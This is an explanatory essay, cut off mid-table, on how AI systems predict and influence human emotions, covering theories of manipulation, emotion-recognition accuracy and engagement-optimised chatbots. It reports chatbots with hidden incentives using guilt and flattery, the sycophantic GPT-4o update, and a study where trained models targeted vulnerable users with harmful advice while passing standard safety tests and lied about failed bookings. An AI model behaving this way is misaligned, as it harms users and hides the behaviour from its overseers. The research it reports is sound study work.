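# Using AI to predict and influence human emotions for persuasion and power

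## What does it mean to influence emotions, and when is it manipulation?

Emotional influence by artificial intelligence means using AI systems to estimate how people will feel about a message, product, story or conversation, and to choose or write the version that produces the feeling an operator wants. Advertisers, streaming services, social media platforms, political campaigns and the makers of AI companions (chatbots marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support) have reasons to want this because feelings affect what people buy, watch and vote for. An emotional response is a change in what a person feels. It can show in what they report, their face or voice, body signals such as heart rate, or what they do next. The subject draws on affective computing, a branch of computer science, and on a longer-running philosophical dispute about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

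Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she feels lonely and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot might comfort her honestly, saying that loneliness hurts and that many people feel it, and ask whether there is an old friend she could message tonight. It might instead openly pitch its company's subscription, telling her that it offers longer conversations, what it costs, and why she might like it. Or the company might have instructed the chatbot, without her knowledge, to keep people talking. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, call such an undisclosed goal a hidden incentive. In their version of the case, the chatbot offers to be "the one place you come to" and mentions that it knows she is introverted.

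Each of these replies works on her feelings, and each is persuasion as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) broadly defines it: any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. The sales pitch serves the company, but she can see that it does and discount the enthusiasm. The paper, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, reserves the word manipulation for persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, as the covert push does.

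Changing the story produces other kinds of influence. If the chatbot claims to be a human volunteer, it deceives her by causing a false belief. True statements can also deceive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), gives the example of a seller who stresses that a house has needed no repairs in ten years while knowing that it will need plenty in the next six months. If the company threatens to publish the user's confidences unless she renews her subscription, it coerces her, and she understands what is happening. If the app puts a "call a friend" button at the top of the screen, it nudges her by making one option easier without forbidding any others. Whether nudges manipulate is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate,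 knowing that more patients will then agree to it. Both figures are true, and the surgeon has to mention one of them first.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers mostly agree that the covert push is manipulation, but agree much less about why. The most influential answer in writing about technology is that the influence is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as influencing someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or behaviour without their awareness, or in ways that defeat their ability to become aware of it. Manipulators typically do this by finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and the practice becomes more worrying the better they can target an individual. However, the definition strictly requires only that the influence be hidden. Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence undermines a person's authorship of her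 decisions, because she acts on somebody else's reasons while taking them for her own. If she knows that somebody wants her to stay, she can weigh that fact, and the decision remains hers.

In an account first set out in 1996, Robert Noggle focuses on the state of mind that the influence produces. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. To him, manipulating someone means trying to push one of these away from its standard. A chatbot that leads the lonely user to feel abandoned by friends who were only busy would manipulate her in Noggle's sense, whether or not she notices.

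Susser and colleagues object to Noggle's view with two stories about a martini lover. In the first, friends who want company parade martinis in front of him when he ought not to drink, and he gives in. His desire is faulty, but he saw what they were doing and chose to drink. In the second, he plans to spend the evening drinking, though he agrees he shouldn't. Friends who know he worries about his weight quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, expecting him to see them, and he decides not to drink. His decision is better, but he would still feel manipulated if he found out. I think most readers would find the second story more damaging to Noggle's view, because nothing in the man's mind is obviously faulty.

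The hidden-influence view has its own difficulty with guilt trips that the target sees through. Suppose a user types goodnight, the chatbot answers that it will be sad without her, and she stays even though she knows the company earns more when she does. Susser and colleagues accept that, on their view, this is not manipulation. If she could not resist, the chatbot coerced her, and if she could, bad reasons moved her. Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, finds that implausible. One of his examples is a marketing expert nearing thirty who sees more and more advertisements for baby products, understands exactly why she is seeing them, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. He also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether a car salesman's trick counts as manipulation depends on whether the buyer sees through it. Policy would then drift towards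 training the public to be warier and away from restraining the people who use the tricks.

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator M acts manipulatively towards a person S when two things hold:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method.
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons S has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

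Klenk's definition concerns carelessness about the method of influence. A company might sincerely believe that more conversation is good for lonely people and still meet the definition, if it would have used the guilt-inducing goodbye whether or not that line showed the user any reason to stay. A drawback of the definition is that it also covers parents who get small children to bed by whatever works. Klenk accepts this because he treats manipulation as a description and leaves open whether a given case is wrong.

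Noggle has since revised his view to cover open pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2025 "Mistake Account" holds that manipulative pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, works when the target acts against her better judgement, which is the same kind of mistake as a false belief or a misplaced feeling. Other philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any single definition will fit every case.

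### When an emotional appeal is legitimate

An emotional appeal is a message meant to work by arousing a feeling, and none of these accounts makes it manipulative in itself. If a user describes crushing chest pain and a chatbot frightens him into calling an ambulance, the fear fits the facts (Noggle's test), the chatbot has concealed nothing (Susser's), and the fear itself shows him why he should act (Klenk's). The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they teach the viewer nothing new. Much moral argument also appeals to feeling, by asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of an action.

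Susser and colleagues argue that the influence of graphic cigarette warnings is not hidden, because an ordinary smoker who sees a diseased lung on the packet can easily guess that health officials want to inform and disgust her. If the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would drink instead, the same image would be a hidden influence.

Political examples are harder to settle. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign broadcast the "Daisy" advertisement, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion and a voiceover insinuates that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, observes that commentators often treat the ad as a textbook case of manipulation, although it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. If the test is whether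 the fear fit the situation, the answer depends on how likely Goldwater was to start a war, and viewers in 1964 disagreed about that. Measuring how afraid a message made people is therefore not enough to establish that it manipulated them.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, while outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action is bad for the person. The friends with the calorie articles did process harm but not outcome harm. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum similarly distinguish the economic losses that online manipulation can cause from what they consider its deeper harm, to people's autonomy.

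Researchers measure process harm and outcome harm differently. Akbulut and colleagues assess process harm by propensity, or how often a system uses manipulative tactics, and outcome harm by efficacy, or how far people change after talking to it. Legislators may use other criteria, and the European Union's AI Act ties its prohibition to significant harm.

### Describing emotion to a machine

A system that predicts or influences emotions needs a way to represent them. One method uses named categories, such as the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of six (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), which has shaped many of the databases used to train emotion-recognition software. Another places emotions on continuous scales, most often valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Contentment, for example, is pleasant and calm, while grief is usually unpleasant and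 fairly low in arousal. The scales handle mild and mixed states better than a list does, but they put fear and anger close together because both are unpleasant and agitated. This makes them less useful to an advertiser who wants to know whether a burglar alarm ad frightened viewers or angered them.

Affective computing is the field that builds systems to recognise, interpret or simulate human emotion. It takes its name from a 1995 paper by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which she expanded into a book in 1997. Picard wanted machines to interpret people's emotional states and adapt their behaviour accordingly. Much of the early work analysed faces, voices and skin conductance. The software usually learned to reproduce the label a human observer would give, which may not match what the person felt.

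Current chatbots work mainly from words. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on enormous quantities of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It generates its reply piece by piece, using the conversation so far. The company that deploys it can also supply standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the user normally does not see and which can introduce a hidden incentive in a single sentence.

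Whatever the technology, emotional influence of this kind runs as a loop with four steps:

1. Observe the person: the words she types, the hour, what she clicked on or lingered over before.
2. Predict how she would react to each of several possible messages.
3. Choose or write the message with the best predicted result.
4. Measure what she actually does, and use it to improve the next prediction.

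For the lonely user, the measured result might be minutes of conversation. If guilt-inducing goodbyes keep people online longer, a system that tries many goodbyes and keeps the ones that work will end up using them, even if it has no concept of guilt.

This is a problem for the accounts of manipulation, because perhaps nobody intended the guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests variations of a platform's content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, and raises the question of whether such an algorithm can manipulate. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires an intention to hide the influence, so for them the answer depends on what the people running the system intended. Klenk's account applies more easily, because an operator who rewards a system for longer conversations and never checks how it prolongs them is careless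 about reasons in the way he describes.

### Reading an experimental effect

Researchers also use the fourth step of the loop, measuring the result, to find out whether any of this works. The standard tool is a randomised experiment. Shen and colleagues recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, who each picked an everyday question to ask a chatbot and rated their agreement with a related statement on a slider from 0 to 100. For the question about loneliness, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. They then randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot, some with a harmful hidden incentive, some with a benevolent one and some with none, and asked for the rating again after the conversation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, mood, prior opinion and everything else, so any later difference larger than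 chance would produce comes from the chatbot.

Suppose agreement rises from 40 to 52 among people who talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive, and from 40 to 45 among people who talked to one without. The effect is the difference between the two increases, 12 minus 5, or 7 percentage points (pp). This is an average, so everybody may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot. Yes-or-no outcomes use the same unit but are easier to misread. If purchases rise from 2% to 3% of visitors, the increase is 1 pp, but it can also be reported as a 50% increase.

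The size of a reported effect depends on the comparison group and on how the study measures change. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, the control group did not chat but read information cards that also favoured one side. The measured effect is therefore what a conversation adds to slanted reading, and a comparison with no information at all might well give a larger one. Shen and colleagues' main outcome is the absolute size of each person's shift, which counts a move of ten points away from the chatbot's goal the same as a move of ten points towards it.

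The cause of an effect can be unclear even when the effect is large and well measured. In the manipulative conditions of Shen and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot had both a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, so either could explain a difference from the ordinary chatbot. A conversation also combines facts, flattery, personal detail and time spent on the topic. To show that emotion caused the effect, an experimenter has to vary only the emotion and hold the rest constant, which is difficult when a language model writes a new text for every participant.

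## How well can AI predict what people will feel and how they will react?

A system that chooses messages for the feelings they will produce first has to predict how a person would react to each one. Developers have tried to do this from faces, voices, written words and simulated brain activity, and most recently by asking an LLM to read a conversation and guess. Their accuracy figures are hard to compare because each method measures accuracy differently. A face-reading program, for example, can score 90% by agreeing with a trained observer, even if nobody asked the person on camera what she felt. Most of these methods predict an audience's average reaction much better than an individual's.

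### Faces

Facial coding turns video of a face into a list of muscle movements and then, in a separate step, into emotions. The first step uses the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It gives every visible movement a number, such as 4 for a lowered brow, 6 for a raised cheek and 12 for a lip corner pulled upwards, but attaches no emotional meaning to them. Human coders train for weeks and work through video frame by frame. This is far too slow for commercial use, so companies automated it. Affectiva, which Rosalind Picard co-founded in 2009, sells software that infers emotions from faces, and advertisers use such products to test commercials on viewers. Microsoft once claimed that its service could detect eight states from a face, including contempt and "neutral".

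Software detects facial movements well under good conditions. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 90% agreement with expert coders when faces are posed, well lit and seen from the front. Everyday pictures are harder. In a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms trained on a million images had accuracy below 83%. They also scored below 0.65 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged movements that were really there with the share of real movements that the software found. F1 is more informative than accuracy here because most movements are absent from most pictures, so a program can look accurate by answering "absent". Computer vision has improved since 2017, but that doesn't address the paper's main objection, which is to inferring emotions from the movements.

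A scowl reveals anger only if people usually scowl when they are angry and rarely scowl when they are not, across situations and cultures. In the accepted manuscript of their review, Barrett and colleagues drew on 47 studies with 3,599 participants (the published version covers 76 studies). In those 47, they report, the expected facial pattern appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes on average, and its intensity correlated at 0.32 with measures of the emotion. Both figures are above chance, but a system that relied on the expected facial pattern would miss about four in five emotional episodes.

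False alarms may be a bigger problem, and most studies don't report how often they occur. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 viewers are angry and that 19% of them, nine or ten people, scowl. If 5% of the other 950 scowl because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes, that adds about 47. Roughly five in six scowls would come from people who aren't angry. Smiles are unreliable too. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced the cheek-raising smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than how happy he said he was.

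Researchers can't check the software against the body either, because Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or neural measure that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. In anger, for instance, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore have to rely on self-reports and observers' judgements, so what the industry calls accuracy is agreement between people.

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in an accompanying article. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a summary by the publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, they argued that the problem is looking for only six emotions, and only in the face. They count more than 20 emotions, which people express through face, voice and body together, in ways that vary by culture and situation. They argued that large datasets and machine learning should be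 able to find this richer pattern.

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) later tried this on a large scale. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, they collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes, and asked the viewers what they had felt. The average of everybody's expressions for a video predicted the average reported feeling well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. The researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, because people in pilot versions had said they were holding back. Viewers at home get no such instruction. Several of the authors worked at Google or at Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-measuring software.

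This result is compatible with Barrett's. If each viewer's face is a weak and noisy sign of feeling, averaging over many viewers cancels much of the noise. The setting also matters. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis, found correlations between how strongly players felt and how strongly they showed it of 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. These correlations compare each player's own reactions from point to point, in a situation that produces strong feelings. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found even moderate consistency for only three of 13 emotions: fear, happiness and surprise. This evidence suggests that facial coding can plausibly identify which moment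 of a comedy made a test audience laugh, but that an app can't rely on it to judge whether one user is sad.

### Voices and words

Voice analysis software measures features of a recording, such as pitch, loudness and speed, and a model trained on labelled clips converts them into a named emotion or a position on the valence and arousal scales. Text analysis estimates emotion from written words. Older programs counted words from lists of positive and negative terms, so they tended to classify "Great, another delay" as praise. An LLM processes the whole sentence and the text before it.

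As with faces, accuracy here usually means matching the labels of human observers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) write that software recognizes emotions from video, audio and text as accurately as humans do, even in natural material, but they cite a 2018 article for this. Software that matches human observers may still be wrong about what someone feels. If a caller hides her irritation from human listeners, the labels used to train the software won't include it.

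Text has a large advantage over facial expressions because people often write down what they feel. A user who types that she is lonely has volunteered a self-report, the same kind of evidence that researchers use to check other measures of emotion.

### Predicted brain activity

Another approach predicts how a typical brain would respond to a video, without needing a viewer. Meta's research laboratory built the best-known models of this kind. One of them, *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), uses existing AI models to turn a film's images, sound and dialogue into numbers. A further network, trained for the purpose, then uses those numbers to predict functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) readings, which track changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. TRIBE won the 2025 Algonauts competition, in which 263 teams predicted brain responses to films.

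The second version appeared in May 2026. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on long brain recordings from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. They measured how well its predictions correlated with recorded brain activity for films and podcasts that were not in its training data. On their cleanest dataset, the predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the figure for the median participant. The model therefore predicted the average response better than a typical participant's scan did. It also reproduced some known findings about emotion. For sentences about emotional pain and physical pain, it predicted different activity in two regions where real scans also show a difference.

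Accurately predicting a person's brain activity still falls short of predicting what they feel. Barrett and colleagues note that the brain patterns one study reports for anger or sadness tend not to reappear in the next. Brain predictions fall even further short of predicting behaviour, and d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model how it produces actions.

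There was some reason to hope that brain activity predicted by AI might in turn predict behaviour. Earlier researchers had found that measured activity in reward regions helps predict which songs become popular and which crowdfunding projects succeed. *ViASNet* (2026), a paper on video advertisements, cites similar work that used electrical brain recordings to predict the commercial success of film trailers. Using AI predictions, if they worked, would be much cheaper than putting people in scanners or electrode caps, as those studies did.

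Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested this by running TRIBE on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos. They reduced its output to a curve of how strongly each video was predicted to drive the brain from second to second, then compared that curve with YouTube's record of which moments people replay. After they removed the general tendency to replay certain parts of a video, such as openings, the correlation was 0.058, which they could not distinguish from zero. The loudness of the soundtrack had a similar correlation with replay, 0.040. The sample was small and every video was already popular, so a true correlation of up to about 0.1 is possible, but the data make anything above 0.14 unlikely.

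They also found that anyone selling such a product could easily overestimate its accuracy. They trained a second model to predict replays from the predicted brain activity, and it reached a correlation of 0.47. But a rule that ignored the brain activity and guessed the average replay curve of other videos also reached 0.47. With a stricter correction for timing, the trained model's predictions matched a video's own replay curve no better than an unrelated video's (0.14 against 0.15). The model had learned the usual shape of a replay curve but nothing about the content. Sahu and Pandey suspect that the averaging that makes TRIBE good at predicting a typical brain also removes the variation that behaviour depends on.

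### Emotional intelligence tests

LLMs do very well on the tests psychologists use to measure people's understanding of emotions. In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, ten times each. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people, mostly students, who took the tests when they were being developed.

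In a typical question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the test-taker picks which of five emotions he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is relief. Other questions ask what to do about a feeling, such as how to respond when a colleague in tears says he has been dismissed and you have a meeting in ten minutes. Some of the questions are available online, so the models may have been trained on them. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap was as large as on any other test (86% against 56%) on a test whose questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests, which 467 people found about as difficult overall as the originals. Stronger models have since replaced all six models tested.

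These scores show that LLMs know a great deal about how emotions usually work, but predicting how a particular person will feel is a different task. The question about Alfonso contains everything the test-taker needs, and the correct answer follows from a theory of which situations produce which emotions. The correct answers to other questions come from a panel of experts or a theory of how to handle conflict. A real Alfonso might have been hoping for a reference from that supervisor, or might dread the replacement. He would then feel something other than relief, and a model that answered "relief" would be wrong about him despite giving the correct test answer. Schlegel and colleagues also note that real conversations are ambiguous and incomplete in ways that test questions are not. The tests come from Australia and Switzerland, so the right answers might also differ elsewhere.

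### Predicting one person's change of mind

Shen and colleagues tested LLMs on the harder task of predicting belief change in their hidden-incentive experiment, PUPPET. The 1,035 participants filled in a long questionnaire about themselves and talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns about work, money, privacy, health or relationships. Three of the chatbot's six versions had access to the participant's profile. The four versions with a hidden incentive used randomly chosen tactics such as guilt, flattery or invented scarcity.

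For example, someone who asked whether to start investing rated the statement that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. People's ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points out of 100. Exposure to a harmful incentive about doubled the odds that a person would shift towards the harmful belief. A smaller repeat of the study with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced shifts of almost the same size.

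Shen and colleagues then gave the finished conversations to four LLMs, along with the statement and the person's starting rating, and asked each model to predict the final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual change ran from 0.38 to 0.46, with GPT-4o the highest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for:

0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.21

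So the best model accounted for about 21% of the differences in how far people's beliefs moved. As a rough guide, if changes of belief followed a bell curve, a model this good would correctly pick which of two people had moved further in the chatbot's favour about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The models predicted with some accuracy who would move and in which direction, but they predicted very poorly how far. Their root-mean-square error, which penalises large misses heavily, was 20 to 22 points on the 100-point scale. Predicting the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22, the standard deviation of people's changes. The models' average miss was 14 to 17 points. People moved by 15.7 points on average, so predicting "no change" every time would have given an average miss of 15.7. GPT-4o beat that by a little over a point, and Llama 3.1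 did slightly worse.

Even this modest result came from favourable conditions. The models read the whole conversation, including participants' replies such as "I hadn't thought of that", which partly reveal how the person reacted. An operator deciding what to say next has to predict the reaction before seeing the reply. Some of the correlation might also come from the starting rating alone, because someone who begins at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise.

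The personal profiles helped surprisingly little. They included age, income, work, personality scores, moral values and life goals, roughly what an advertiser might want. With them, GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453. Only DeepSeek V3.1 improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. This counts against the idea that a personality profile makes someone predictable. Personal data could still help with persuasion, since a model might use it well in choosing a message even if it uses it badly in predicting a number.

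Shen and colleagues also tried four existing methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive language. Almost all of the resulting scores were nearly uncorrelated with how much people's beliefs changed. The exception, a simple rating of how persuasive the chatbot was overall, had a correlation of 0.137. People can ignore an obvious guilt trip yet change their beliefs a lot after a calm suggestion that no detector flags. A company that screens its chatbot for manipulative phrases therefore learns little about how much the chatbot changes users' beliefs.

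### Who is persuadable?

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show how beliefs changed during it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's initial positions and asked them to rate their belief again after each of its messages. The researchers sorted the ratings of 84 people into two groups. Beliefs barely moved in one group of 44, while those of the other 40 people moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back. Averaging the two groups would show a moderate, steady shift that hardly anyone experienced.

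The researchers also scored each of GPT-5's messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. In a small sample of 32 conversations, more emotional messages were not associated with larger shifts overall, although a separate analysis linked emotional language with being in the group that shifted. The researchers did not randomly assign emotional content, so both results are weak evidence about cause.

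Testing thousands of messages on simulated people is less expensive than testing them on real ones, and it usually means telling an LLM to play a person with a given opinion. Moore and colleagues show that these simulations can be badly wrong. They tested a crude persuader that repeated one sentence every turn, saying that the statement under discussion was true (or false). This repetition moved the simulated people more than GPT-5's actual arguments did. In one case, GPT-5 argued against letting governments censor the internet and left the simulated person almost exactly where it started, at about 3 on a 100-point scale, while repetition moved it to 92.

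Their alternative keeps an explicit record of several linked beliefs, each with a probability. For the claim that social media makes people stupid, one of those beliefs might be that short videos damage attention. Each argument shifts the probabilities of the beliefs it bears on, the shifts spread to linked beliefs, and an LLM then writes the reply. The simulated person resisted persuasion by repetition alone. An LLM judge scored its behaviour 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for plain LLM simulations. In a pilot on a single topic, the new model was only slightly better than plain LLMs at matching specific people, with errors of 0.143 against 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moore and colleagues do not treat the difference as decisive.

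### Prediction without emotion

All of these methods try to estimate a feeling, a brain response or a belief. A business often doesn't need to estimate any of these to predict what customers will do. For example, a shop can train a model on millions of past visits to predict the probability of a purchase from the hour, the device, the pages viewed and the time spent on each, without any labels for sadness or ratings of arousal. The shop can easily check the predictions against whether customers bought something.

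A model that predicts behavior without identifying emotions can still exploit them. If people who scroll through an ex-partner's photographs at two in the morning are more likely to order food, the model will show them a food advertisement then, whether or not loneliness is the reason. Rules aimed at emotion recognition could miss this system, and so could an engineer who searched its code for references to feelings.

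## How do AI systems learn which emotional appeals work?

A shop that can predict purchases from clicks can also find out which messages cause people to buy. It only has to try several messages on enough people and measure the result.

### Testing messages on people

The simplest method is an A/B test. A company randomly shows some users version A of a message and others version B, then keeps whichever gets more clicks, purchases or minutes of use. Researchers run the same kind of randomised experiment. Half the users keep getting the worse version until the test ends.

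Bandit algorithms send more traffic to the better version while the test is still running. One of them, Thompson sampling, shows each version in proportion to the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. It still tries the weaker version occasionally, in case the early results were bad luck. A contextual bandit also considers the person and the situation, so it can learn that one message works better late at night, or on people who have recently stopped replying.

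Suppose a language-learning app sends 500 people the reminder "Your lesson is ready" and another 500 "Your tutor is sad that you gave up". Of these, 20 people click on the plain reminder and 30 on the guilt-inducing one. Thompson sampling would then give the guilt-inducing version to about 92% of the next users. If the click rates hold, 10,000 guilt-inducing reminders bring back 600 people, compared with 400 for the same number of plain ones.

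Suppose recipients rate their mood from 0 to 100 an hour later, and the average is 70 after the plain reminder and 66 after the guilt-inducing one. Among 10,000 people, the guilt-inducing reminder would then produce 200 extra lessons but lower mood by a total of 40,000 points. If everyone's mood fell equally, 94% of that loss would be among people who never clicked. The app doesn't measure mood, so the algorithm selects the guilt-inducing reminder.

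### What the objective leaves out

In mathematical terms, the system looks for a rule for choosing a message *y*, given what it knows about a person, *x*, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[R(x, y)]

R is the measured response, and E is its expected value over all the people and messages. In the example, R is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so guilt scores 0.06 and the plain reminder scores 0.04. R doesn't include mood, so the scores would have been the same whether mood dropped by four points or forty.

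The formula also leaves out whether the message is true (it wasn't, since no tutor was sad), whether the lesson served the user's own goals, and whether she would object if she knew why she had received that reminder. To add any of these to R, an operator has to measure it. Clicks are immediate and free to count, but regret may take months to appear and usually requires a survey.

### From choosing messages to training chatbots

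A/B tests and bandits choose among messages that already exist, but an LLM writes a new reply every time, so no single reply gets enough trials to test. Developers can instead train a second model, called a reward model, on past conversations to predict what result a reply will get. In best-of-several selection, the chatbot drafts a few replies and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust the chatbot itself until it tends to write high-scoring replies at the first attempt.

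Chai Research tested the first method on users of its app, which offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it. Choosing the best of four drafts by this measure made conversations 51% longer on average. Choosing from 16 drafts added about another 14%.

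In a separate 30-day test, rewarding replies that kept the conversation going lengthened conversations by 24% and raised the share of users still returning on day 30 by 12%. Rewarding replies that users did not ask the chatbot to rewrite raised that share more, by 25%, although it lengthened conversations by only 4%. Irvine and colleagues did not measure users' feelings, so better stories could explain these gains as easily as emotional pressure could.

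*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used a more emotional signal, the hearts that users of its chatbot can put on replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained a version of Llama 3 to write replies that would receive them, with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received them on 0.128% of replies, up 28% from 0.100%.

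The trained chatbot's tone was more cheerful, but its replies were about the same length. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, which suggests that the chatbot received more hearts mainly because it was warmer, not because it gave better information. The chatbot's average helpfulness score fell by 16%.

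Meta's chatbot also began saying goodbye too often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and some of those replies ended conversations for no reason. Similar methods produced longer conversations at Chai and premature goodbyes at Meta because the two companies rewarded different things.

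### The over-flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. AI researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

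OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' ratings instead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

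OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company changed several things at once and did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the ratings. An A/B test that measures the same kind of approval the training rewards is also a weak check on that training, since flattery tends to raise both the test results and the reward.

### Finding the users who reward harm

Companies can't ethically train a chatbot on real people to see how harmful it becomes, so researchers have used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot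 learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond this way, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged only them. Many of these descriptions hinted that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared without such hints. The training objective favours targeting because a chatbot scores higher when it gives each group the answer that group likes than when it treats everybody alike.

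Such targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When trained models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

Two remedies partly failed. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in one setting, where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, this filter stopped the lies and the chatbot began talking people out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

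Williams and colleagues designed some of their simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows what training does with such users but provides little evidence of how common they are in reality. The GPT-4o episode suggests that real users' ratings can also favour excessive agreement, at least enough to matter when developers give them weight.

### Moloch's Bargain

Competition might make this worse, since a company that holds back could lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell electronics, win votes for congressional candidates and get likes for posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The audience compared two drafts at a time, and the researchers trained each model on the draft the majority preferred. In a second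 version, each model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers told the models to stay faithful to the source material throughout.

The table shows results from the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean that the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against original | Behaviour flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
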